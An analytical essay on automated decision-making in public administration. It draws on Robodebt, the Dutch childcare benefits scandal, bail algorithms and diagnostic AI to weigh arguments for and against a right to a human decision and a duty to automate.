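Robodebt, the Australian scheme behind the half a million flawed debt notices, applied a formula and did not need AI. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes that automated decision-making includes systems that only apply a formula. From 2015 Australia's welfare agency compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the income in their tax records. The benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records typically gave only a total for a longer period, often a year. The software divided that total evenly across the fortnights.

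Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Her tax records show A$26,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each fortnight on benefits and owes A$5,850, when in fact she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, so the errors affected people with casual, seasonal or interrupted work.

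The scheme also reversed the burden of proof, so the state no longer had to show that a recipient owed the money. Staff could previously ask employers for payslips when the figures differed. Under Robodebt, the agency told the recipient to explain the difference, sometimes years later. If she did not reply or could not find her payslips, it used the average.

The debts were unlawful because the statute required the agency to use her actual fortnightly income, which cannot be worked out from an annual average. The government conceded this in a court case in November 2019. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Santow and Sacher (2026) put the cost of redress at about A$2 billion and write that the stress contributed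 to self-harm in some cases.

Almost all of the fault lay in the policy, which treated an average as proof and made the recipient disprove it. The software divided correctly, and a clerk with a calculator and the same instructions would have produced the same false debts. Automation made the policy cheap enough to apply to hundreds of thousands of people and removed the staff who might have noticed that the debts made no sense. Officials reviewing every notice would not have helped if their instructions were to accept the average.

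Software played a larger part in a later Australian failure. Brennan and colleagues report that in 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the employment department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' income support under an automated compliance system. In the report's subtitle, the Ombudsman described the problem as "when the law is changed but the system isn't".

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

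The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare allowance, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Unlike Robodebt, this case involved a self-learning model. The model gave applications risk scores, and officials examined those with the highest scores without seeing what had caused them. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

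The model helped officials choose whom to investigate, but the law determined the consequences. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If a mother received an allowance of €12,000 for the year, owed a contribution of €1,000 and could prove that she had paid only €700 of it, the tax authority demanded the whole €12,000 back. The highest Dutch administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could take the circumstances into account.

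Officials also caused harm without using the model. Anti-fraud teams suspected whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to all of the agencies' customers, including parents who had done nothing wrong.

If the tax authority had picked applications at random instead of using the model, it would have removed the discrimination in the scores, but a parent with €300 missing would still have had to repay €12,000. Far fewer families would have faced financial ruin if it had recovered only the money in dispute, although the checks would still have been discriminatory if it had kept the model. An audit limited to the accuracy of the scores would have missed the harm caused by the repayment demands.

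### Can existing administrative law cope?

*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) argues that American administrative law can already accommodate automation, including systems whose results are hard to explain. Courts have never demanded exhaustive reasons. An official who fines a company for storing food too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate but need not explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could state its algorithm's goal, describe in general terms how the algorithm works, and show that it meets the goal at least as well as the existing process.

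Coglianese adds that automation could even advance the aims of administrative law. Much of that law exists to control officials who might shirk, favour particular interests or take bribes, and an algorithm has no such motives. Designers also have to specify an algorithm's goal mathematically, which may push legislators to be clearer about what they want. Coglianese worries most about the loss of empathy, because people also need to be able to speak to a human who acknowledges their situation.

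Robodebt supports part of this argument. The existing statute was enough to make the debts unlawful, and comparing averaged incomes with real payslips, the kind of validation Coglianese recommends, would have exposed the error. But the scheme ran for about four years before the government conceded in court. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the royal commission on Robodebt recommended a general law on automated decisions in July 2023. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government was still consulting on one in September 2026, when Chaney introduced her own bill.

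The thermometer comparison also makes the software seem easier to check than it is. Nobody can check a hardship score the way an engineer checks one thermometer against another, because hardship, unlike temperature, is partly a judgement about what the state should expect people to bear. The agency could compare the scores with officials' past decisions, but a close match would show only that the software repeats those decisions, including the bad ones.

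American rules on delegation suggest some limits. When Congress gives power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it must be especially explicit about questions of major importance. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) applies these rules to the use of AI to govern AI, but they fit a benefits office too. "Reduce fraud" would be a poor principle for a benefits algorithm because it does not settle how many honest claimants the agency may wrongly accuse for each dishonest one it catches. The software's designers will decide that unless the legislature or a responsible official does.

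Caputo also draws on the rule that an agency must give its true reasons for a decision and may not make up a plausible justification afterwards. Courts can enforce this rule even when they lack the expertise to judge the decision itself. Caputo thinks that techniques for examining how an AI system works could eventually give people more assurance that its stated reasons are the true ones than they have with human agencies. Without that assurance, a fluent explanation may mislead. If the tenant's letter gives her income as the reason but the score depended on her postcode, the payslips she collects for her appeal will make no difference.

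## Are there decisions that only a human may take?

A legislature can relax the limits that its administrative law places on automation, and Australia's Parliament has already let software take some discretionary decisions about disability support. The remaining question is whether some decisions should be reserved for humans even when a statute allows machines to take them.

An argument that only a human may take a certain decision has to hold even if a program is as accurate as human officials, treats groups equally and explains its results. If a housing agency's program makes too many mistakes or discriminates, the agency can repair it or stop using it, so those faults do not show that the decision must always be left to a human.

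### A proposed right to a human decision

Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, proposes seven new human rights for the age of AI, including a right to a human decision and to human-to-human interaction. Some of the reasons for this right are practical. AI systems may be unsafe, biased or opaque, so people should be able to opt out when this threatens their rights. These practical reasons weaken as the systems improve.

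The other reason to reserve some decisions for humans is dignity, and better software would not remove this concern. Shany argues that an algorithm treats a person as a set of data rather than as a moral agent with feelings and aspirations, and that people may find it humiliating to be under a machine's authority. An AI system also cannot feel empathy. Human rights law prohibits inhuman treatment, but according to Shany nobody has yet interpreted this prohibition as a right to be treated by humans.

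The new right would cover decisions with significant consequences, such as those on immigration status, benefits, jobs, credit and medical treatment, as well as recommendations that people routinely follow. It would also cover sensitive encounters, for example between a doctor and a patient or a welfare officer and a claimant. AI could still be used in all of these, as long as there was either effective human oversight or an accessible appeal to a human who could really reconsider the result. The tenant could therefore insist that a person review her refusal, but possibly only after the agency has sent it.

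States could limit the right to a human decision under the usual test for qualified rights, which would let software keep calculating taxes and issuing parking tickets. But Shany thinks the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR are too generous for a human right, and that even a person's consent should not always be enough to allow an automated decision. Society has its own interest in keeping people closely involved in criminal cases and in life-and-death decisions in health care, whatever the individual prefers.

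Shany sees signs of growing international support for such a right. China's data protection law lets people reject significant decisions made by a machine alone, and the African Union's Malabo Convention also restricts such decisions. Italy's AI law of September 2025 leaves responsibility for a decision with the public official or judge. But these rules differ considerably, and Shany concedes that most existing texts lack the reach or status of human rights treaties. The Council of Europe's negotiators also removed a right to human review from their draft AI treaty. For now the right is a proposal, and Shany recommends starting with a non-binding text.

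### A right to a human judge

A bolder claim about courts is that existing law already requires a human. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) guarantees a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. Satterthwaite (2025), the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, maintains in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, a report to the General Assembly, that this right requires access to a human judge.

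If that is correct, a state could not replace judges with software to save money or clear a backlog, because the UN committee that oversees the covenant regards the right to such a tribunal as absolute. Satterthwaite would apply this to small claims as well, because a small sum can matter a lot to the person claiming it.

The covenant does not say that a tribunal must be human, and a special rapporteur's reading does not bind states, so the force of that reading depends on the reasons for it. The judges whom Satterthwaite consulted said that family cases need human understanding and that only a human verdict can guarantee a defendant's dignity. Some added that AI cannot reason and so cannot give reasons. That objection is weaker now that AI systems write detailed legal arguments. An AI system's stated reasons may not be its true ones, but the same doubt can arise about a judge.

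Judicial independence is a stronger reason to require human judges. A government that wants to influence human judges must pressure many people, some of whom may resist, whereas whoever controls a program that decides cases could change thousands of outcomes at once. Satterthwaite reports that courts in China already use AI tools to monitor judges' decisions, which encourages judges to conform. The concern about independence is a strong argument against software that a ministry or a company controls, but a weaker one against software that the courts own and test themselves.

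Having a judge make the final decision may not be enough to keep that decision independent. Satterthwaite points out that an AI summary that omits some of the evidence can lead a judge to disregard that evidence, even though the judge signs the judgment and believes it to be independent.

### Someone who could stand in the dock

Some legal scholars, among them Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, argue that people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A judge who sends someone to prison is subject to the same criminal law and could in principle be tried under it. The judge also knows what it would mean to lose five years of one's life. A machine has no liberty to lose, however accurate its decisions are.

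Taken literally, the argument would disqualify many human judges. Judges who are citizens decide deportation cases every day although they cannot be deported, and few judges will ever need housing benefit. A looser version requires only that the judge could suffer the same kind of loss, such as losing liberty, a home or a family. This version is most persuasive for criminal punishment, which expresses blame on behalf of a community that includes both the judge and the defendant. It gives little reason to require a human to decide whether the tenant's income is above a limit.

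A related argument is that somebody must bear responsibility, which is true but does not mean that the responsible person must take each decision. Under Australia's disability law, the chief executive is responsible for decisions that no human has seen. Reserving a decision for a human requires the further claim that, before certain things happen to a person, someone should have to face the choice and live with having made it.

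### Lethal force

In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that it might be wrong to use autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Heyns accepted that such weapons might one day comply with the laws of war and that they would not kill out of panic or revenge. But Heyns thought that a human being should deliberate before taking a life and carry the weight of that choice, and that a machine that cannot die or understand what death means can do neither.

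One difficulty with this objection is that soldiers already kill people they have not considered individually. A gunner who fires at coordinates on a map may know nothing about the people there. If each victim must be considered individually, much of ordinary warfare is also unacceptable. The objection is stronger as a claim about the decision to attack, which a commander can deliberate over even without knowing who the victims will be.

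A human decision does not guarantee respect for dignity either. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) cites a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked airliner in certain circumstances, because doing so would treat people as objects. Humans would have given the orders, so the wrong lay in what the state proposed to do to people rather than in who decided.

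Huq rejects a general right to a human decision but sees a possible exception for lethal drones. Full automation makes each use of force cheaper, so a state may use force more often. If a human role slowed the use of force without seriously harming the war effort, a state might be obliged to keep that role, regardless of what a machine can understand.

No treaty settles whether some decisions may be taken only by a human. The 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN agreement under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without deciding to negotiate legal rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and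 left its content and legal status open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition.

Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Because the conference works by consensus, a few states can keep blocking a treaty that most of the others want.

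### Huq's objections

Huq argues that every machine decision already involves humans, because people choose the training data, set the goals and maintain the software. A right to a human decision therefore has content only if it requires a human to look at the case after the machine has classified the person. Huq considers four justifications for such a right against the state and finds that none supports it in general.

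The first is accuracy. American courts require a process that keeps the overall risk of error acceptably low, but they don't guarantee a correct result in every case, and even criminal trials convict some innocent people. Huq thinks machines will often make fewer mistakes than humans on tasks that both can do. If so, a person who wants an accurate decision on such tasks should ask for a machine.

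The second justification is the affected person's interest in taking part. This includes the dignity argument, which Huq says assumes without evidence that people feel more respected by a human. A welfare claimant may have to explain personal failures to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry and may dislike her. Some people would rather deal with software, and Huq mentions users of a therapy chatbot who find it easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged". This is a good objection to forcing human contact on everyone, but a weaker one to Shany's proposal, which would normally let each person choose.

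People also want a hearing because they may have information that the machine lacks. Huq discusses a case described by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only when one conscientious person looked into the result. The tenant whose file contains a namesake's salary is in much the same position.

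Huq accepts that such cases are troubling but doubts that a right to human review is the answer. Human reviewers make mistakes too. In 2005, the US Supreme Court gave judges more discretion by making the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. The differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply and almost doubled in some jurisdictions. The people who appeal are also not always those whom the machine's decision has wronged. Wealth and education may have more influence on who appeals, and a reviewer cannot easily tell honest appeals from dishonest ones.

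Suppose the agency's software refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and that 40 of the wrongly refused claimants and 60 of the rightly refused ones appeal. If the reviewers correct 30 of the 40 wrong refusals and wrongly grant 10 of the other 60 claims, the number of errors falls from 100 to 80. If they correct only 20 and wrongly grant 30, it rises to 110. Review therefore reduces errors only if the reviewers correct more mistakes than they make.

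Counting errors this way treats them all as equal. A family that loses its home because of a wrongful refusal suffers more than the public does when the agency pays one claim too many. The second case has ten more errors than before, but 20 families have the money for their rent. A human rights court might reasonably prefer that result, and Huq's argument about the total number of errors does not rule it out.

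Huq also argues that new facts often make no difference, because the law lists in advance which facts count. If the only test is whether income is above a limit, an official must refuse the tenant when her income is above it, whatever else she tells them. But the tenant says the agency has recorded the wrong income, and income is one of the facts that count. Huq would deal with faulty records through audits and better data, which would help future claimants. The tenant needs her rent this month, and European human rights law gives her a remedy for her own case. She needs a quick way to correct her file, whether a person or a machine provides it.

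### Mercy and individual judgement

Someone may accept that a decision is correct and still hope for mercy. Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can have a right to it. Huq is right about the outcome, but the rule against fettering discretion still requires the director to consider a hardship waiver for the tenant who owes €900. This duty is a better basis for human involvement than Huq allows, although it applies only where the law leaves a choice open.

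Huq's third group of justifications concerns how the state reaches decisions. One is that the state should act for reasons. Huq answers that officials and courts often act without giving any, and that the designers of a program build their reasons into it in advance. The other is that the state should treat people as individuals rather than as members of a statistical group. Huq finds nothing wrong in principle with using group data to make predictions, though blaming someone for a past act is different. States already rely on evidence about whole populations when they require seat belts or school vaccinations, and Huq sees no reason why such evidence should be inadequate for bail or parole.

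Suppose 100 passengers are on a tram and the operator has sold only ten tickets. An inspector who fines a passenger at random will be right nine times out of ten. But the fine doesn't depend on whether that passenger paid, so it gives nobody a reason to buy a ticket. An inspector who asks to see the ticket has evidence that would have been different if the passenger had paid. Huq concludes that statistics alone are a poor basis for assigning blame. This does not show that the inspector must be human, because a ticket machine can also check one passenger at a time.

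### Effects on the whole system

The last justification is that human decisions may have good effects beyond the individual case. They slow down the use of state power and may prevent officials from trusting machines too much. They also leave room for the law to develop as judges meet new situations. Huq shares some of these concerns but thinks an individual right to a human decision is a poor way to address them. Regular audits would detect excessive trust in machines more reliably than scattered appeals. A right also does little to correct an imbalance of power if the people who hold it are isolated and the state can put pressure on them in other ways.

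Huq's alternative is a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's common standards of performance, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. Huq leaves open exactly what those last three require. This use of "well-calibrated" is broader than the statistical one, in which a fraud score is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the claims it rates as 20% likely to be fraudulent turn out to be so.

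Such a right would protect more people than individual appeals do, because one successful case could improve a system that handles thousands of claims. But the person affected could find it hard to use. The tenant can see that her income is recorded incorrectly, but she can't see the training data. A system may also meet every standard and still be wrong about her. If it decides 100,000 claims and gets 99% right, 1,000 people receive a wrong decision. They also need a way to contest their own results, which the law could provide alongside the broader right.

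### Do humans and machines decide differently in kind?

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Solove and Matsumi argue that handing a decision to a machine changes what the decision is about, because machine decisions give more weight to what can be measured. They therefore reject the comparison behind much of this debate, in which humans decide badly and machines do the same job better.

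Criminal sentencing is their clearest example. An algorithm can estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but it cannot determine how much that likelihood should count in the sentence. Unlike a guilty verdict, which can be correct or incorrect, a four-year sentence can only be more or less just, depending on what one thinks punishment is for. The prediction may also draw attention away from that question, because it is a number and seems objective. University admissions raise a similar problem. A college may want consistent standards, a balanced class and room for an unusual applicant, and there is no formula for trading these off.

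Solove and Matsumi add that emotion can improve a decision by helping people notice what matters. Huq is more wary of empathy. Officials do not feel it equally for everyone, so giving them more freedom to act on it can also let in prejudice. Huq points out that Britain's National Health Service expresses compassion through a general system and does not depend on the kindness of individual officials.

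Solove and Matsumi had in mind mainly tools that turn data into scores, but current AI systems can read the tenant's letter about her hardship, discuss the competing considerations and recommend an exception. It is no longer convincing to say that a machine can only handle numbers. But being able to discuss values does not give a system the authority to choose between them when citizens disagree. A legislature could make that choice in advance and have software apply it, as Australia has tried to do with its published lists of circumstances. Solove and Matsumi's argument is strongest in cases that the drafters of such a list did not foresee.

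### What people's sense of fairness can prove

In a 2025 judgment that Satterthwaite quotes, the Supreme Court of Pakistan wrote that people see justice as legitimate when they believe another human being has "truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". This is partly a claim about what people think, and some evidence supports it. In a 2018 study by Binns and colleagues, which Huq quotes, some people thought the very idea of an algorithm making an important decision from past data was unfair. Research associated with psychologist Tom Tyler also links a chance to be heard by an official with greater willingness to obey the law afterwards, although Huq notes that other scholars have recently challenged that evidence.

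Neither finding isolates the effect of having a human decide. To isolate it, an experiment would have to give people the same hearing, reasons and outcome, and change only whether a person or a machine decided. Otherwise, people who object to a machine's decision might be objecting to not being heard, which they would also object to if an official had decided.

Clear evidence that machine hearings reduce trust in the courts would give a government good reason to be careful, but it would not show that the hearings are unfair, because people can misjudge a procedure. In 2018, after pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, replaced a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes with human judgment, and then found far fewer defective pipes. Attitudes may also change, and Huq suggests that what seems dehumanising today may seem ordinary to the next generation.

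The law gives some weight to appearances. As Satterthwaite notes, a judge must be impartial and must also appear impartial to a reasonable observer. But a reasonable observer's view may differ from that of a majority in a survey. If a court's software had a good record and was open to public inspection, a judge might decide that a reasonable observer would trust it even though many people did not.

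### What each position would reserve

Satterthwaite takes the strictest position, reserving every final judicial decision for a human, however small the claim. Heyns would also reserve the decision to kill for a human. Shany covers far more decisions but usually requires only that a human be available to oversee or reconsider them. The requirements are stricter for criminal cases and for life-and-death decisions in medicine.

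Huq does not recognise an individual right to a human decision on any matter, but argues against using machines for decisions where there is too little data, no measurable outcome to predict, or an ethical component. Solove and Matsumi quote the ethical limit with approval but offer no fixed list of their own. Huq treats the limit as technical, so a sufficiently capable machine could remove it, whereas Satterthwaite's limit would remain however capable machines became.

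They come closest to agreement on criminal cases. Satterthwaite wants a human there because a fair tribunal requires one, and Shany wants one because society should not give up its role in such decisions. Solove and Matsumi argue that sentencing involves moral choices that cannot be settled by prediction. Huq agrees only in part. He would let machines make the predictions involved in bail and sentencing, but thinks that many of the questions a criminal trial settles have a moral side that machines cannot yet handle. In the tenant's case, none of their arguments rules out using software to compare her income with the legal limit, provided that she can get a mistake in her file corrected. But the hardship waiver requires a moral judgement about whether the state should make this particular woman repay €900, and on both Huq's view and Shany's, the agency should not leave that judgement to a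 machine alone.

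## When do human rights favour giving the task to a machine?

Keeping a decision with a human can also harm the person affected. Suppose the housing agency receives 3,000 claims a month and its officials can decide just as many, but 12,000 older claims are waiting. The tenant will wait about four months for an answer and may lose her home in the meantime, even if the official who opens her file makes no mistake. If software granted 1,000 straightforward claims a month, the backlog would disappear within a year. An agency that turns down such software should be able to justify that choice, because it affects people's rights.

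### Rights that human decisions can fail

The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a court hearing within a reasonable time. The European Court of Human Rights expects states to organise their courts to meet this standard, so a permanent backlog does not excuse delay. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also entitles people to have EU institutions handle their affairs within a reasonable time.

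Neither text requires a state to use a machine. A state can also shorten the wait by hiring staff or simplifying its rules, and if software quickly but wrongly refuses the tenant's claim, she still has to wait for an appeal. The right to a timely decision favours software most clearly when the software can grant sound claims quickly and the realistic alternative is another year of delay.

Other rights concern the quality of a service. Shany points to the right to the highest attainable standard of health, in the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. Technology partly determines what is attainable, so a patient could argue that a hospital should use an AI system that diagnoses her illness more reliably than its doctors. Disabled people could make a similar claim about support services, and victims of human rights violations could make one about faster compensation. The covenant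 also contains a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, which Shany calls "relatively obscure".

Shany would build on these rights with a new right of access to AI systems that are reasonably available and cleared for use. States could phase in access as their budgets allow, and the systems would have to be safe, reliable and consistent with privacy and equality. The proposal is compatible with Shany's right to a human decision, since a patient could ask for the machine's diagnosis and still insist on discussing it with a doctor. But a right to use an AI system demands less than a right to have the system make the decision.

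### A duty to automate

*Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to deploy it, wherever it outperforms people. In some circumstances, the law would even prohibit human intervention. Lobel notes that lawmakers insist on human involvement most firmly where the stakes are highest, even though human mistakes do the most damage there. Many laws restrict automation, but almost none require it.

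Aviation already requires automation in some cases. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. Lobel also cites the legal scholar Colleen Chien, who argues that states should use automation to clear the criminal records of people who qualify, instead of making them apply. This may be the strongest case for a duty to automate, because the legislature has already decided who should benefit and paperwork keeps people from getting what the law promises them.

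Lobel objects that much of the present debate lists the failings of machines without asking whether people do better. A fair comparison would cover accuracy, consistency, safety and speed, as well as how many people each can serve, how well each can explain its decisions, how easily others can detect its failures, how much it is likely to improve, and who is liable for the harm it causes. For example, an agency that rejects a program because nobody fully understands its reasoning should also ask how well anyone understands the reasoning of an official who decides 100 claims a day.

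Some of Lobel's evidence is less persuasive than the framework. Lobel cites an official American figure that human error causes 94% of serious road crashes, but this does not show how many crashes self-driving cars would avoid, since they may make errors too. A study of child welfare tools found that the tools helped caseworkers and reduced the risk of invasive investigations, which supports giving such tools to caseworkers but not replacing caseworkers with them. Lobel also writes that sentencing tools such as COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, reduce overall racial bias. That depends on how one measures bias, because a tool can treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another.

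Coglianese reaches a similar position in *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay in The Regulatory Review. It builds on Huq's case against a right to a human decision and argues that people should be able to insist on the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. If machines do better in the respects that matter, there is at least an initial case against a right to a worse human decision. Coglianese notes that some people now wait years for an administrative ruling. eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers with a fully automated tool. Customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. Coglianese expects that people may one day claim a right to a machine decision, but wants agencies to test, validate and repeatedly audit their systems.

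Both proposals are hard to apply without an agreed goal by which to judge what is "better". Everyone wants aircraft not to collide, but people disagree about how much hardship should excuse a debt. A duty to automate is therefore most plausible for tasks with a correct answer that someone can check afterwards.

Human rights law also usually lets the state choose how to meet its obligations, which counts against a general duty to use any particular technology. If the agency can cut the tenant's wait to two weeks by hiring officials, she has no obvious right to make it buy software instead. She would have a stronger claim if the agency already owned a tested program that could grant her benefit today and left it unused without a reason.

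Lobel attributes much of the resistance to machines to bias, such as a preference for the status quo, and mentions experiments in which patients gave up better health care to have a human decide. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, distinguish the reasons more carefully: some people don't know why algorithms perform well, some forgive a human error more readily than the same error by a machine, and others want to keep control of their own affairs. Better information could correct the first two reasons, but wanting control is not a factual mistake. A patient may knowingly accept a less accurate diagnosis, just as she may refuse a helpful treatment. Offering her the machine respects that choice, but banning human intervention would override it.

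### Judges, algorithms and bail

The best-known attempt to compare a machine with human officials concerns bail in the United States. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends heavily on a prediction of whether the defendant will return to court and, in many places, whether he will commit a crime in the meantime. Detention takes away his liberty before any court has found him guilty, so a bad prediction has serious consequences for his rights.

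Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to predict defendants' behaviour and compared the results with judges' decisions in New York City. According to Technotrends' *Reducing Crime with AI*, they estimated that the algorithm could reduce the jail population by 40% without increasing crime, while also reducing the disproportionate number of Black and Hispanic people in jail. To find out where judges went wrong, they also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges often treat uninformative details as evidence.

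The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, says that across criminal justice, different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and a single judge may vary from one day to the next. A defendant jailed because of such variation has a serious complaint, even though a human heard the case.

However, the 40% estimate assumed that the algorithm's choices would replace those of the judges. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) cites a large randomised field trial that later tested a different arrangement, in which judges received risk scores but still decided for themselves. The scores had little effect on whom they detained. This result does not refute the 2017 estimate, but it shows that accurate predictions do not by themselves get people out of jail. Judges must also weigh things the algorithm did not predict, including how serious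 the alleged crime is.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Estimates like the one for New York face a problem that researchers call selective labels. A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict, and here the earlier human decision determines whether anyone can observe it. The court finds out whether a defendant would come back only if the judge releases him. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive beyond criminal justice. An employer sees the work only of the applicants it hired, and a bank sees repayments only from the customers it lent to.

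The missing outcomes matter because judges know things that are not in the data. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases 60 whose families have come to court and offered to help, and 6 of them, or 10%, fail to return for trial. The judge jails the other 40, who lack this support. An algorithm that uses only the records estimates that 10% of all these defendants would fail to return, so it recommends releasing all 100 and predicts 10 failures. If 30% of the unsupported defendants would have failed to return, the total would be 18. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates which ignore unrecorded information may be badly biased.

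Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this by using differences in how lenient judges are. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, a stricter one releases 80, and chance determines who gets which judge. Because the outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 are all known, the researchers can let the algorithm pick 10 of them to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 get into trouble, it has chosen better than the strict judge. But this method cannot test a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does.

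Researchers have to make assumptions about what people denied bail would have done if released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* reports that models behave differently depending on the method used to fill in these missing outcomes, and that every method relies on assumptions nobody can verify. A claim that the machine outperforms the judge may therefore depend partly on the method chosen.

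The missing outcomes also affect human decisions. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* points out that mistakes become visible only after a lenient decision. Judges may read in the newspaper about a dangerous man they released, but they will never find out that a man they jailed was harmless. This may push officials to decide more harshly, and a program trained to imitate them would do the same.

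Benefits agencies can deal with the problem more easily than courts can. Even after refusing the tenant, the agency can still check whether her income was below the limit in March. It can take a random sample of, say, 500 refusals, have experienced staff investigate each one thoroughly, and estimate how many eligible people it turned away. Counting successful appeals would not be enough, because many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal.

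### Diagnosis in simulated patients

Medicine offers a cleaner comparison, since researchers can use old cases in which the correct diagnosis is known. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which it also announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system simulates a panel of clinical experts working through a case together. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the project, describes the test, in which 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* were turned into simulated encounters. The doctor or AI system chooses which questions to ask and tests to order, a separate language model supplies the findings from the case, and the doctor or system then commits to a diagnosis.

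According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO got 83% of a set of very hard cases right. Physicians got 36% when they could use textbooks and the internet, and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A cheaper version of the system solved 81% of the hard cases.

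These are large differences, and the emergency cases suggest that the system can do more than solve medical puzzles. Still, access to references alone raised the physicians' score on the hard cases by 14 percentage points, which suggests that their working conditions matter a good deal. The physicians were also generalists working alone, whereas a hospital patient with a baffling illness may see several specialists. The cases were simulated, so the study could not show whether patients would recover sooner. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the researchers will next test the system on patients in the emergency waiting rooms of a Boston hospital.

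Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had published a study of another AI model in April 2026. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) described the study as a real-world test. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called the paper excellent but its press release too optimistic. The model suggested possible diagnoses as a second opinion and did not make decisions or manage patients in real time.

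Under the right to health, this evidence already gives patients a reasonable claim to a second opinion from a machine where a suitable system is available and affordable. Their claim to treatment without a doctor is weaker, because neither study tested such treatment.

### What calibration guarantees

Coglianese, following Huq, wants machine decisions to be "well-calibrated". In the narrower statistical sense, the term means only that scores match observed frequencies, so that about 200 of every 1,000 claims given a 20% chance of fraud are fraudulent.

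Calibration is valuable because it lets an official take the number at face value, but a calibrated program is not necessarily useful. If 5% of all claims are fraudulent, a program that gives every claim a score of 5% is perfectly calibrated but does not help the agency decide whom to investigate.

A score can also be calibrated for the whole population but wrong for part of it. Suppose 1,000 people have a 20% score, of whom 800 belong to the majority and 200 to a minority. If 190 of the majority claimants and 10 of the minority claimants have committed fraud, the total is 200, which matches the score. But only 5% of the minority claimants have committed fraud, so the score overstates their risk fourfold. An agency should therefore check calibration within each group using a random sample of claims, because otherwise it will learn the truth only about the people it chose to investigate.

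### When fewer mistakes fall on the wrong people

Suppose 9,000 people are entitled to housing benefit, 8,000 from the majority and 1,000 from an ethnic minority. Officials wrongly refuse 8% of each group. The agency tests a machine that wrongly refuses far fewer people overall, but at different rates in the two groups.

| Eligible claimants | Wrongly refused by officials | Wrongly refused by the machine |
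|---|---|---|
| Majority: 8,000 | 640 (8%) | 320 (4%) |
| Minority: 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 130 (13%) |
| All: 9,000 | 720 (8%) | 450 (5%) |

The machine would spare 270 families a wrongful refusal, but it would also wrongly refuse 50 more minority claimants than the officials do. An eligible minority claimant would be more than three times as likely to be refused as an eligible majority claimant. An agency would miss these problems if it looked only at the last row.

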